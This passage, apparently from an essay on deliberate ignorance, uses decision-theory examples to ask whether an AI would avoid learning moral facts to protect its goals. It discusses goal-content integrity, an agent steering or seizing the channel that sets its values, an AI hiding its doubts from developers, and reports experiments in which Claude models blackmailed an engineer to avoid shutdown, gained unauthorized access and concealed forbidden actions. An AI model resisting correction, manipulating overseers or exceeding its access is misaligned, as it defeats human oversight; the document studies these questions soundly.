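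Now suppose she thinks r is 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9, with the chances given below. The average is 0.68, just high enough to keep her from smoking on either day. Her doctor offers to tell her the true value of r, but only today.

| True risk | Chance | What she does if she knows | What that is worth to her today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | Smokes on both days | 30 |
| 0.6 | 40% | Smokes on both days | −30 |
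| 0.9 | 40% | Doesn't smoke | 0 |

Knowing is worth 0.2 × 30 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, and not knowing is worth 0, so she should decline the information. Learning the middle figure harms her because it is low enough to weaken her resolve but too high for smoking to be worth it. In an example from Mariotti and colleagues, the risk is equally likely to be anywhere between some minimum and certainty, and ignorance is better than full information if that minimum is above one third.

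In this example, the offer of information has to expire today, because tomorrow's self would accept it. No later self smokes, so tomorrow's self has no one to restrain by staying ignorant. In Carrillo and Mariotti's own model, however, each self in turn can have a reason to stop learning.

Galanis (2021) calls the assumption that fails here dynamic consistency. Under this assumption, a plan is best by an agent's later preferences exactly when it is best by her earlier ones. Jakobsen (2017), in *Dynamic (In)Consistency and the Value of Information*, models the situation with two decision makers. One ranks sources of information, knowing that the other will act on the information and may want something different. Seen this way, the smoker's refusal isn't strange, since people often have good reason to keep information from someone who would use it against their wishes.

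The model assumes that a smoker foresees her own weakness, but real smokers often don't. In a field experiment, Chaloupka, Levy and White (2019) found that smokers overestimated their chance of abstaining in future by more than 100%. A smoker who is overconfident that she will quit tomorrow would ask her doctor for the figure.

Ignorance can also serve an agent's short-term desires. *Strategic self-ignorance* describes an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58% of people chose to ignore free information about calories. Those whose health was at risk then ate significantly more. The paper attributes this to a desire to enjoy the meal without guilt. The smoker stays ignorant because the average risk frightens her into abstaining, whereas these diners seem to have stayed ignorant to avoid being frightened into eating less.

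### Experiences that change what people care about

In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something that no description could convey and thereby changes what they care about most. Her imaginary example is becoming a vampire. All the vampires recommend it, but the bite itself may make people like being vampires. Her real examples include emigrating, joining the military and having a first child.

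Paul's main worry is that a person can't evaluate such a choice beforehand, because she doesn't know what either the experience or her later self will be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* surveys the replies. Elizabeth Harman thinks someone who has looked after a much younger sibling knows a fair amount about being a parent. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe. It seems reasonable to look. Paul answers that many people want to choose by what the experience would be like for them, and that someone who relies on other people's verdicts isn't choosing that way.

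Someone who judged only by her present aim would need to know much less. Suppose a novelist cares only about her books. She expects to write ten if she has no children, eleven if she has a child and still cares as much about writing, and four if the child becomes what matters most. By the formula, she should have a child only if q is below 1/7, or about 14%. She can estimate those numbers by counting other novelists' books, without knowing how parenthood feels.

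Hardly anyone decides this way, and the novelist sounds a little inhuman. Many people who choose to have a child expect to love it for its own sake and are glad of that. If they already want to become someone who loves their child this way, the change serves their present aims, and they have no reason to avoid it.

### Keeping one's goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists goal-content integrity among several things that would be useful for almost any final goal. An AI that wants paperclips will probably make more of them if it still wants them next year, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to its final goal. It should still change its intermediate goals whenever it finds a better plan.

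Bostrom allows four main exceptions:

- Others may be able to see an agent's goals, so it may gain by changing them, for example to become a trustworthy partner.
- Others may simply care what its goals are, which gives it a reason to satisfy or frustrate them.
- It may have a goal about its own goals, such as wanting to become compassionate.
- Part of its goal may take up a lot of memory and hardly ever matter, in which case it may delete that part.

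Bostrom also expects most agents to want many kinds of information, but he notes that the formal case for this relies on idealizations, such as the assumption that other agents can't see inside this one. The case also assumes that learning won't change the agent's goals. When it might, the agent's desire for information conflicts with its desire to keep its goals, and the threshold for q determines which it should act on.

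Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop the first exception in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*. Suppose Alice can help an AI make 10 extra paperclips, and it promises her 3 of them. Once she has helped, the AI will do better by its own goal if it keeps all 10. She foresees this and doesn't help. If the AI visibly changes its goal so that it hates breaking promises, she will help, and it will end up with 7 extra paperclips instead of none, which makes the change worthwhile by its original goal.

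It wouldn't work for the AI to keep its old goal and behave as though it had the new one, because Alice responds to the goal itself. Miller and colleagues therefore expect such goal changes mostly where other agents matter to the AI and can at least partly observe its goal. The AI must also expect the change to serve its current goal better, which means, in the terms used above, that L is greater than V.

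In an even odder case, a paperclip maximizer expects to meet agents who will want to harm it, so it visibly changes its goal to detesting green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to spite it, which serves its original goal.

A series of such changes can still end badly. Suppose the paperclip maximizer allies itself with an AI that wants thumbtacks, and each agrees to care equally about both. They then meet a stronger AI that wants thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Both agree because, by the goals they now share, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. Each change was an improvement by the goals held at the time, but the original paperclip maximizer now wants to get rid of paperclips. It could have guarded against this by making the first change on condition that any later change also serve its original goal, though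 a partner would trust it less if it kept that condition.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has. An agent that drops a goal doesn't fail in this way beforehand, because it is still pursuing the goal, or afterwards, because it no longer has the goal.

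That may be right about an agent that drops a goal. It doesn't help the campaigner, because she decides to listen before any change in her goal. She still wants to save the forest when she asks the logger to go on talking, and if q is 20%, she is choosing worse means to that aim. A climber who takes a sleeping pill halfway up a mountain makes the same kind of mistake, because she still wants to reach the summit when she takes it, even though she won't care once she is asleep.

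### Agents that learn what to value

Programmers might want an AI's goals to change as it learns, since they are unlikely to get the goals right the first time. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) studies agents that work out their values from evidence, for instance by asking people questions. Such an agent's existing values can give it a reason to steer the evidence, which Armstrong calls motivated value selection.

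His example, borrowed from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, is an agent that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It is 50% confident that it ought to value cake and 50% confident that it ought to value death. It can ask its programmer which is right, and it will fully accept the answer.

Suppose the agent mistakenly judges its later acts by its present, divided values. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5 because each counts at half weight. If it asks, it will either bake one cake, worth 0.5, or cause three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, which is less than 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

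It should judge each act by the values that would be correct if it got that answer. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and not asking is still worth 1.5, so it should ask. For this agent, learning what to value is like the farmer learning about her soil.

The problem returns if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it works out that the programmer will say "cake", but by design its values don't change until it hears this. It doesn't ask, because asking will lead it to bake one cake, worth 1, whereas not asking leaves it with 1.5. If cakes were the easier thing to make, it would be eager to ask, and might give up a good deal to hear the answer.

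Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics, which requires that no action the agent takes change the average of what it expects to value later. An agent that is sure it will hear "cake" must already value cake. The creationist's credences had to meet the same condition if she trusted herself to learn properly.

The condition has to hold given every relevant fact, or the agent can still gain by avoiding information. Suppose an agent is 50% confident that each of two things is the right one to value. It can make three of one or one of the other, and will find out which is easier to make before acting. If it doesn't ask the programmer which to value, it will make three of the easier one, for an expected value of 1.5. If it asks, it expects the programmer to name the harder one, which would lower the expected value to 1. The agent therefore has a reason not to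 ask, even though asking would leave it 50% confident of each on average, since either could be the harder one.

An agent that wanted a particular answer could try to influence it instead of avoiding the question. Armstrong suggests it might ask leading questions or pick people who are tired, and in extreme cases bribe them or take over the channel and supply the answers itself.

Armstrong also describes an agent that is indifferent to having its values changed. It fully pursues its first goal until its programmers make an approved change, then pursues the second. It gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change, so it has no reason to manipulate anyone, but it also has no reason to seek correction. Armstrong sees it as a template for better designs.

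### Binding oneself or asking someone else

An agent who fears what she would do with information has other ways to protect herself. The smoker has four options, which rank as follows by her present wishes:

| | What it is worth to her today |
|---|---|
| She learns the risk and can't bind herself | −6 |
| She learns nothing | 0 |
| Her doctor tells her only whether the risk is 0.4 | 6 |
| She learns the risk and can bind herself | 12 |

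If she could commit to a plan, she would smoke today and not tomorrow whenever the risk was 0.4 or 0.6. That would be worth 40 at a risk of 0.4 and 10 at a risk of 0.6, for an average of 12. Ignorance is a poor substitute for self-control because it also deprives her of information in the cases where knowing would have helped.

The doctor's partial report works because it tells the smoker only whether the risk is 0.4, the figure she could safely act on. If the doctor says it isn't, the risk is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.9. The average is 0.75, which is enough to stop her smoking. The report is true, but it doesn't let her work out whether the risk is 0.6, and knowing that it was would tempt her to smoke.

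An honest doctor can't always manage this. If the highest risk were 0.7 instead of 0.9, the same warning would imply an average risk of only 0.65, and the patient would smoke. For the warning to deter smoking, the doctor would have to leave at least half of the patients at 0.6 unwarned. Mariotti and colleagues find that the best possible report often leaves people unwarned even though they would like a warning. They also show that a tobacco lobbyist would choose the dividing line that kept the most people smoking, while a health authority would choose the one that kept the fewest.

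The campaigner could send a colleague to talk to the logger and report only the names of the woods. She would get her 10 acres without hearing about the town. But the colleague might be won over too, and would then be in charge of gathering information for her campaign. A safer choice would be somebody who does the job well but never cared much about forests.

She could also hand over the decisions along with the information. Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues, in *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, mention blind trusts, which keep politicians from knowing what they have invested in. If the campaigner put her funds into a trust that could only buy forest, she might save 80 acres even after changing sides. L would rise from 5 to 80 and her threshold from 9.5% to about 33%, so she could talk to the logger much more freely.

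Binding herself also has drawbacks. She would have to set up the trust before hearing the logger, and her later self might look for ways to undo it. If what he told her showed that the campaign really was a mistake, the trust would still go on buying forest.

### Why the present aim should decide

So far, we have judged an agent's choice by the aim she has when she makes it. But if the logger wins the campaigner over, the campaigner will know everything she knows now and more, so it seems odd to judge by the aim of her less informed present self.

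Sometimes both selves are better off with ignorance. If the smoker asks for the exact figure and smokes on both days, tomorrow's self enjoys her own cigarettes but also faces the illness that today's cigarettes may cause. By her reckoning, she is 20 units worse off than if neither had smoked when the risk is 0.4, and 80 worse off when it is 0.6. Her average loss is 36, compared with 6 for today's self. Carrillo and Mariotti prove a similar result for their model. In any equilibrium with this kind of ignorance, all the selves do better than if they learned everything.

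If an agent's present and later selves would disagree, as the campaigner's would, one answer is that she, like the preacher, can decide only by her current goals. This explains why agents would protect their aims, but it doesn't show that the aims deserve protecting. It also lets the later self decide by her own goals. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that the money will make him lose his ideals. He asks his wife to regard him as having ceased to exist if that happens. If present aims have authority just because a person has them now, he can dismiss that request once his aims change.

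Richard Pettigrew would instead weigh the values of a person's past, present and future selves together. Suppose a woman now values a childless life at 8 and life as a parent at 5, but as a parent she would value it at 12. If her later self gets a weight of w and her present self gets 1 − w, parenthood is worth 5 + 7w, which is more than 8 when w is above 3/7. Paul objects that this treats a person's future selves like other people. The method also assumes that the 5 and the 12 are on the same scale. Another problem is that it could recommend a drug that made someone ecstatic about counting blades of grass, if she would enjoy it enough.

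It seems better to ask how the aim would change. The grass-counter's drug gives her no reason to care about grass, but the logger might tell the campaigner something she would recognize, even now, as a good reason to care less about trees and more about the town. As Bostrom says, people often don't know precisely what their final goals are. If the campaigner wants to protect whatever is most worth protecting, and acres of forest are only her best guess at what that is, the change would correct her guess without altering her real aim.

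She can allow for this in the formula. Suppose she thinks that if the logger wins her over, there is a 50% chance that he will have corrected her, which would be worth as much to her as saving 110 acres. Otherwise he will only have charmed her, and she would get only the 5. Her average L is then 57.5, which raises the threshold from 9.5% to 19%. If she thinks there is a 15% chance that he will change her mind, she should let him talk.

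## Would an AI have a reason to avoid moral facts?

The logger might show the campaigner that her aim was a mistake. An AI might learn the same about its own aim from moral philosophy, if there are moral facts, meaning truths about right and wrong that hold whatever anyone thinks. Suppose a paperclip maximizer would lose interest in paperclips once it understood those facts. Studying ethics would then be as risky for its present aim as listening to the logger was for the campaigner's. Some people see hope in the same supposition, and expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to learn what is right and then do it, whatever goal its makers gave it.

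### The optimistic argument

The hopeful conclusion needs three premises:

1. There are moral facts.
2. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds people at nearly every kind of thinking, would learn them.
3. Learning them would motivate it to act on them, strongly enough to override its other goals.

Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He labels the premises moral realism, moral cognitivism and moral internalism, but he means more by the last two than philosophers usually do. Cognitivism is normally the view that moral claims are true or false, and he adds that any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which are true. Internalism is normally the view that moral judgments bring some motivation to act on them, and he adds that this motivation compels the agent to act. The argument depends on these stronger versions because a slight reluctance to harm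 people wouldn't stop a determined paperclip maximizer.

Häggström is sceptical. He remarks that if all three premises held, we would live in a beautifully benign universe, whose laws guaranteed that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter would strive towards the good. Even someone who found each premise fairly likely should hesitate to accept the conclusion. If she gave the first premise a probability of 0.7, and each of the others 0.7 given those before it, the probability that all three hold would be only about 0.34.

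Specialists are divided on two of the premises, moral realism and internalism. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of metaethicists (philosophers who study the nature of morality), in which about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. About 41% favoured internalism and 45% favoured externalism, the opposing view. These totals don't show how many hold both views that the argument needs. The overlap could be from about 7% to 41%, and it would be 27% if the two opinions were unrelated. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would put the overlap below 27%. Many internalists also hold only a weak version of the view, so few specialists are likely to accept everything the argument requires.

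*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, aims for a more modest conclusion. It assumes moral realism and argues that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, so they should tend to have true moral beliefs. It also argues that believing an act is wrong is a very good reason and motive for not doing it. A superintelligence will therefore probably have final goals that fit its moral beliefs, and will probably be moral. The essay doesn't rule out a superintelligent paperclip maximizer, but it denies that high intelligence leaves an agent's final goals almost entirely open.

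One commenter replied that these tendencies might be weak, and that an AI barely clever enough to overpower humanity could be far from clever enough to be sure of finding and accepting moral facts.

A more basic difficulty is that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs partly because true beliefs are useful. A paperclip maximizer studies metallurgy because this helps it make more paperclips. If learning some truth would lead it to make fewer, it has no such reason to learn it, and its intelligence may help it see this. So the tendency could hold for beliefs in general but fail for the moral beliefs that the argument is about.

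### Whether intelligence is enough to find them

Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could be true even if any fully rational agent would comprehend the moral facts, and comprehending them necessarily moved an agent to act. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve goals, so an agent could excel at all of these and still lack some other faculty needed to fully comprehend morality.

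His example of such a gap comes from Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, though when Tuesday comes he suffers like anyone else. Parfit thought this preference irrational. But the man could plan his life around it with great skill, so he needn't be unintelligent.

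Philosophers who share Parfit's view distinguish procedural from substantive rationality. Procedural rationality means handling one's beliefs and preferences properly, for instance by weighing competing evidence and avoiding contradictions. Substantive rationality means responding to the reasons that really exist, such as the reason to avoid agony on any day of the week. The man in the example may be perfectly rational in the procedural sense. If knowing moral facts takes substantive rationality, an AI could think for a very long time without getting any closer to knowing them. Its views would become more coherent, but the view that only paperclips matter may already be coherent.

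The optimistic argument gets less support from a comparison with mathematics than it seems to. A defender can point out that a superintelligence would surely discover a great many mathematical facts, though nobody can see or weigh them, and suggest that it would discover moral facts too. But a false belief about numbers usually leads to a contradiction that a careful reasoner will eventually catch, and it is much harder to find a contradiction in the belief that suffering doesn't matter.

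An agent of the kind Bostrom describes would have no reason to avoid reading about ethics, because reading would never give it the understanding that might change its goal.

Another agent might have all the faculties it needed for moral insight and choose not to use them. If it foresaw that moral insight would replace its goal, it would have Bostrom's usual reason for protecting a final goal. Bostrom's list of reasons for preferring less knowledge includes the effort of acquiring it, the advantages of ignorance in dealing with others, and final goals that involve being ignorant of something. He leaves out the danger that knowledge would change the goal. A paperclip maximizer facing that danger would avoid ethics only as a means to more paperclips, and needn't value ignorance in itself.

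If so, the optimistic argument's own premise counts against its conclusion. The more certain it is that moral knowledge would transform an AI, the stronger the AI's reason not to acquire it.

### What moral knowledge would do to the AI

Suppose an AI expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it never studies ethics. Studying would help it predict people and bargain with them, which would let it make another 20 paperclips. Whether it should study depends on the other effects of moral knowledge.

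If externalism is right, learning moral facts may give an AI useful information without changing its goals. Externalists hold that a person can sincerely judge an act to be wrong and feel no motive to avoid it. Their usual example is the amoralist, who understands morality very well but doesn't care about it. Dung mentions psychopaths as possible real cases. An AI like this could learn every moral fact, use that knowledge in negotiations, and keep making paperclips.

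Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Dung argues that this doesn't give the optimist what she needs, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not about what moral judgements cause. Similarly, every widow has lost a spouse, but calling a woman a widow doesn't kill her husband.

Internalists usually accept that a professor could lecture brilliantly on ethics without caring at all about acting morally, but they say that she isn't making genuine moral judgements. By "ought" she may mean only what other people call obligatory, or she may not fully grasp the concept. An AI might likewise say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism implies only that the AI didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung says is "not comforting."

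On this reading, internalism by itself gives the AI no reason to avoid moral facts. It can learn whatever the professor knows and remain as unmoved as she is. Studying ethics might still cause an AI to care, as a matter of psychology, and no definition of moral judgement can settle whether it would.

Weaker forms of internalism help the optimist even less. On some, moral judgement moves only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI may be neither. On others it always brings a motive, but one that stronger motives can defeat. Here is how the AI would fare in each case:

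| Effect of moral knowledge on the AI | Paperclips if it studies ethics | Gain or loss from studying |
|---|---|---|
| None, because moral judgements need not motivate | 1,020 | +20 |
| None, so internalists deny that it makes moral judgements | 1,020 | +20 |
| A slight new motive, which costs it 10 paperclips | 1,010 | +10 |
| A strong new motive, which ends its interest in paperclips | 0 | −1,000 |

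The AI has a reason to avoid ethics only in the last case. The formula for when the campaigner should listen implies that the AI should study ethics if the chance of such a conversion is below 20/1,020, or about 2%.

The AI must also suspect beforehand that learning moral facts could change its goals. If it is sure that morality is a human fiction, it will study ethics to gain 20 paperclips. If it is wrong, its goals may then change unexpectedly. An overconfident AI could therefore be better for everyone else than a cautious one.

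This suspicion is odd in a pure paperclip maximizer, though. Suppose it trusts its learning and thinks there is a 10% chance that study would leave it certain that paperclips are worthless. As with the creationist, its present credence that they are worthless must then be at least 10%. If moral beliefs influence what it does, that credence may already influence it a little, so the AI with the most reason to avoid ethics may care slightly about things other than paperclips.

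An AI could also fear conversion without moral doubts. It might have seen other AIs of the same design abandon their goals after studying ethics, and attributed this to a flaw in how they reason. It would then be like the firm creationist who expected clever arguments to talk her into a mistake.

### Whether it would question its goal anyway

Some philosophers doubt that an AI could be intelligent enough to threaten humanity without also questioning its goals. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that people who expect a superintelligent paperclip maximizer rely on two different ideas of intelligence. An AI that escapes human control would need general intelligence, like ours but greater, whereas the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. General intelligence includes reflecting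 on goals, so a person brought up to count grains of sand could think about whether it was worth doing, and stop.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with a hugely improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a system suppose it could realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. To think of these things, it must step back from the board and consider the wider world. Müller and Cannon ask why it should be able to step back that far and no further. If it stepped back further, it might think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

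They see four ways to resist this conclusion. The AI might be unable to reflect on its goals, or it might never do so. It might reflect but never revise them, or it might revise them but not act on the result. They find none of these plausible, because humans do sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal and would act on whatever goal it ended up with. He doubts that it would often change its goal, because its only standard for comparing goals is the number of paperclips. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above that standard and see that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal. Häggström answered that the final goal of an AI that did so would never have been simply to make paperclips, but to make them until it found something worthier to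 do. He later conceded that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of that kind, which it can't if the Tall Order is true.

He also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from accepting it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. It might similarly stop the Go program from accepting that "killing all humans has negative utility", if by "negative utility" the program means fewer wins at Go. Häggström considers the moral realist's objection that the claim is not about winning at Go, and replies that the program might then accept the claim and still not care about it.

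Dung relies on the same distinction between knowing and caring. An AI might give the best answers to moral questions, and write excellent papers on ethics, without wanting to act on them. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to moral features of a situation and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other, citing the mental deficits of psychopaths. If so, AI systems that became superintelligent would usually develop moral abilities too. Dung replies that Railton's point concerns what such systems could understand, while the orthogonality thesis is about what they would want.

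But people do revise their goals, so Dung has to explain why an AI would be different. One of his answers is that humans' final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which nobody revises. That isn't very convincing, because people have starved themselves to death for a cause. His better answer is that reinforcement learning can make a system excellent at pursuing almost any reward, including a silly one. Developers train many AI systems this way, specifying a reward and adjusting the system to collect as much of it as possible. Some programs trained to play video games have gone round in circles indefinitely because that earned them points. Dung leaves open whether developers could also train broad, real-world competence with just any reward.

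This dispute also affects whether an AI would have a reason to avoid moral reflection. If Häggström is right, a paperclip maximizer can reflect safely, because it will keep judging outcomes by the number of paperclips as it reflects. If Müller and Cannon are right, reflection could replace that standard with a better one. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason, by its present standard, not to start reflecting.

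They could answer that a general intelligence doesn't choose whether to reflect, just as an adult playing chess with a small child doesn't choose whether to notice that the child is upset. That would make it difficult for the AI to avoid moral facts, but it would still have a reason to try.

### An AI that wants to do what is right

Ethics threatens an AI's aim only if the aim might conflict with it. Suppose an AI runs a poultry farm and wants to do whatever is morally right. It is 60% confident that the suffering of hens matters morally. It can keep them in cages, which makes eggs cheaper, or let them roam:

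| | If hens' suffering matters | If it doesn't | Expected value now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cages | −20 | 10 | −8 |
| Free range | 10 | 4 | 7.6 |

If the AI has to choose now, it lets the hens roam, for an expected value of 7.6. If it could first learn the truth about hens, it would choose whichever system was right, for a value of 10, so learning the moral fact is worth 2.4 to it. Like the farmer who learned about her soil, it may change its behaviour a great deal, but its aim stays the same.

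The discovery that nothing is right or wrong, a view called moral nihilism, might seem to threaten even this AI. In *Don’t Stop Believing (Hold onto That Warm Fuzzy Feeling)*, Elliott and Isserow (2021) ask whether an ordinary person should find out if nihilism is true. They conclude that she probably shouldn't, even if an oracle offers to tell her for free. They compare her to a film lover who, like the reader of the crime novel, would do better not to hear the plot. Their conclusion depends on ordinary human preferences, including the wish to have pleasant feelings and the wish to be good. They add that philosophers may have reasons to inquire that outweigh the drawbacks.

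The AI on the farm is different because it cares only about doing right. If nihilism is true, no action is better than any other by the AI's own standard, so it loses nothing by finding out. Finding out also does no harm if nihilism is false.

Such an AI might still be dangerous to people. Häggström recalls Bostrom's scenario in which pleasure is all that matters morally. A superintelligence that acted on this would have strong reasons to convert all the matter it could into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be a human brain. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be for the best, though they don't endorse this.

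### An AI that is loyal to people

Most developers would rather build an AI that does what people want, but such an AI would be in a similar position to the paperclip maximizer. If there are moral facts, they may conflict with what its users want. For example, users may want cheap eggs even though hens matter more than those users think. If the AI's only final goal is to carry out its users' wishes, coming to care more about the hens would make it worse at achieving that goal.

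Suppose an AI cares only about serving certain people, and its service is now worth 100 to them. Studying ethics would improve its advice and raise that value to 105, but there is a 10% chance that the AI would come to put morality above the wishes of the people it serves, which would reduce the value to 40. The expected value of studying is 0.9 × 105 + 0.1 × 40 = 98.5, which is less than 100, so the AI should not study ethics. The argument applies whether its goal is sinister or admirable.

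The difficulty is worse because people may want an AI's help with philosophy. Anyone trying to give AI systems good values, whether a person or an AI, needs some understanding of what values are, and philosophers haven't agreed on that. A competent inquirer should therefore be unsure whether there are moral facts that could override people's wishes. But an AI that takes this possibility seriously can't be completely certain that it ought to do what people want. If developers reward it for unwavering loyalty, they may teach it to reason badly about ethics. It might become confident that there are no moral facts, because that view never interferes with its loyalty. It might profess uncertainty about morality in general but never apply it to its own goals. Or it might keep its doubts and hide them.

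The first two are closer to the self-deception of the wife who explains away her husband's affair than to the ignorance of someone who declines a medical test. They would also be harder for the developers to notice, because the AI would seem well informed.

The conflict depends on whether loyalty includes helping people do what is right. Many people want to do what is right, and would want to be told if they were mistaken about hens. An AI that also served this wish would benefit from studying ethics, because it could tell its users what it had found and let them decide. It has a reason to remain ignorant only if its goal is to satisfy the wishes people have now, or if it would act on its moral conclusions without letting them decide.

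Developers could also divide the work, just as the campaigner might have sent a colleague to the logger. One system could study moral philosophy and report its findings to people, while another carried out their instructions. The second system could remain ignorant of ethics, and people would still get the findings. This would work only if the first system's findings didn't change how it did its own job, and if the people who read its reports could tell good philosophy from bad.

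### Moral teaching in present models

Experiments on current AI systems give some evidence about whether moral teaching changes conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, in fictional dilemmas where misbehaving would serve the AI's goal. In one, the AI could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. In others, it could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

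The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting very similar temptations. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour surprisingly little, from 22% to 15%. They then used transcripts in which the AI again resisted but was more likely to reason about its values, and the rate fell to about 3%. With a larger set of these, about 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words), it fell to about 1%.

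A much smaller set of 3 million tokens worked just as well, although it contained no temptations for the AI. In these transcripts, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this step the rate was 19%, so the quality of the advice mattered. The model trained on good advice also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour, whereas training directly on the temptations made little difference in other situations.

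In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results count against the view that moral teaching can't move an AI, but they don't show that moral *facts* have any special power to motivate. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing the values their developers intended, then trained them further in good behaviour. Two models with identical further training could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed. A text about values can evidently shape a model whether or not the values are correct. Kutasov and colleagues also found that an older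 model misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This suggests that the model's restraint depended partly on which character it was playing, whereas a grasp of moral truth shouldn't depend on the character's name.

Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside the company's models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly. This training is meant to give models good aims and conduct, but Lindsey reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security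 tests. The company attributes them partly to a failure of its own security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault resembles that of the Go program that would rob a bank to win, though on a much smaller scale.

All this evidence comes from training, which is very different from deciding to learn. The campaigner can weigh what the logger might tell her against what she might lose, and then change the subject. A model in training has no such choice, whatever aim it had beforehand. Its developers pick the texts, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until it produces similar ones. The model may also change without weighing any reasons, so the effect can be more like that of the grass-counter's drug than like persuasion.

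The experiments therefore provide evidence about whether moral learning changes what an AI does, but very little about whether an AI would choose to learn. Researchers could test that by giving a model a definite goal and offering it a free text that would help with the task. They could tell some copies that models which read the text usually abandon the goal, and tell others that it has no such effect. If the first group declined the text more often, even when it had nothing to do with ethics, the models would be protecting their goal rather than avoiding morality in particular.

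## Whether an agent can keep itself ignorant

In the experiment just described, the researchers would tell the model which text to avoid. Most agents don't get this help. An AI that wants to stay ignorant of moral facts because they might change its goal must already know something about those facts to work out where they are likely to appear.

### Knowing where not to look

The viewer who hasn't finished her crime series can easily avoid spoilers because she knows which question to avoid. Any answer would spoil her evening equally, so she can leave the room without suspecting a particular character. A paperclip maximizer has a harder task because it is trying to avoid one particular answer and can't be sure which subjects lead to it.

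Suppose the AI has 1,000 free books. Each would help it make one more paperclip, but ten of them contain arguments that would end its interest in paperclips. If it knows which ten, it can skip them and lose only 10 paperclips. If it knows only that they are among the 200 books about people, it has to skip all 200. If it has no idea where they are, it has to skip all 1,000. It could narrow the search by finding out what the ten books argue, but that would expose it to the arguments it wants to avoid.

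Learning which subjects threaten its goal can itself make an agent doubt that goal. Suppose the AI's credence that paperclips are worthless is 10%, and it hears that another AI with the same goal, but a different design, studied ethics and gave up paperclips. It thinks this would happen 90% of the time if paperclips are worthless and 20% of the time if they aren't. Its credence should then rise to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or about 33%. A second, independent case would raise it to about 69%. The effect is smaller if the AIs that gave up paperclips share a design, because a single flaw could explain every case.

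Warnings can also draw attention to an idea. In a discussion of *Negation neglect*, which is about language models that fail to learn negations in their training texts, one commenter imagines a teacher who keeps insisting that Julius Caesar did not invent the spork. The pupil would start to suspect that some people think he did.

Deliberate ignorance is still possible. Suppose the AI drops its goal only once it is 90% confident that paperclips are worthless, and that weaker suspicions don't affect what it does. In the earlier example, it had a reason to avoid studying ethics if the chance of conversion was above about 2%. A good reasoner whose credence that paperclips are worthless is below 1.8% can't think the chance is that high, so it will study. If its credence is already above 90%, it has already dropped the goal. Between those two levels, it may have a reason to avoid studying ethics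 and still be able to do so.

### Not looking and making oneself believe

Avoiding information can be very easy. In the experiment with the stranger's payment, 14 of the 32 people stayed ignorant just by not clicking a button. Making oneself believe something false is much harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) notes that philosophers disagree about almost every aspect of self-deception, including whether it is intentional.

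In *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that nobody can rationally choose to deceive themselves. Suppose overestimating her skill would make a driver calmer but also lead her to stop wearing a seat belt.

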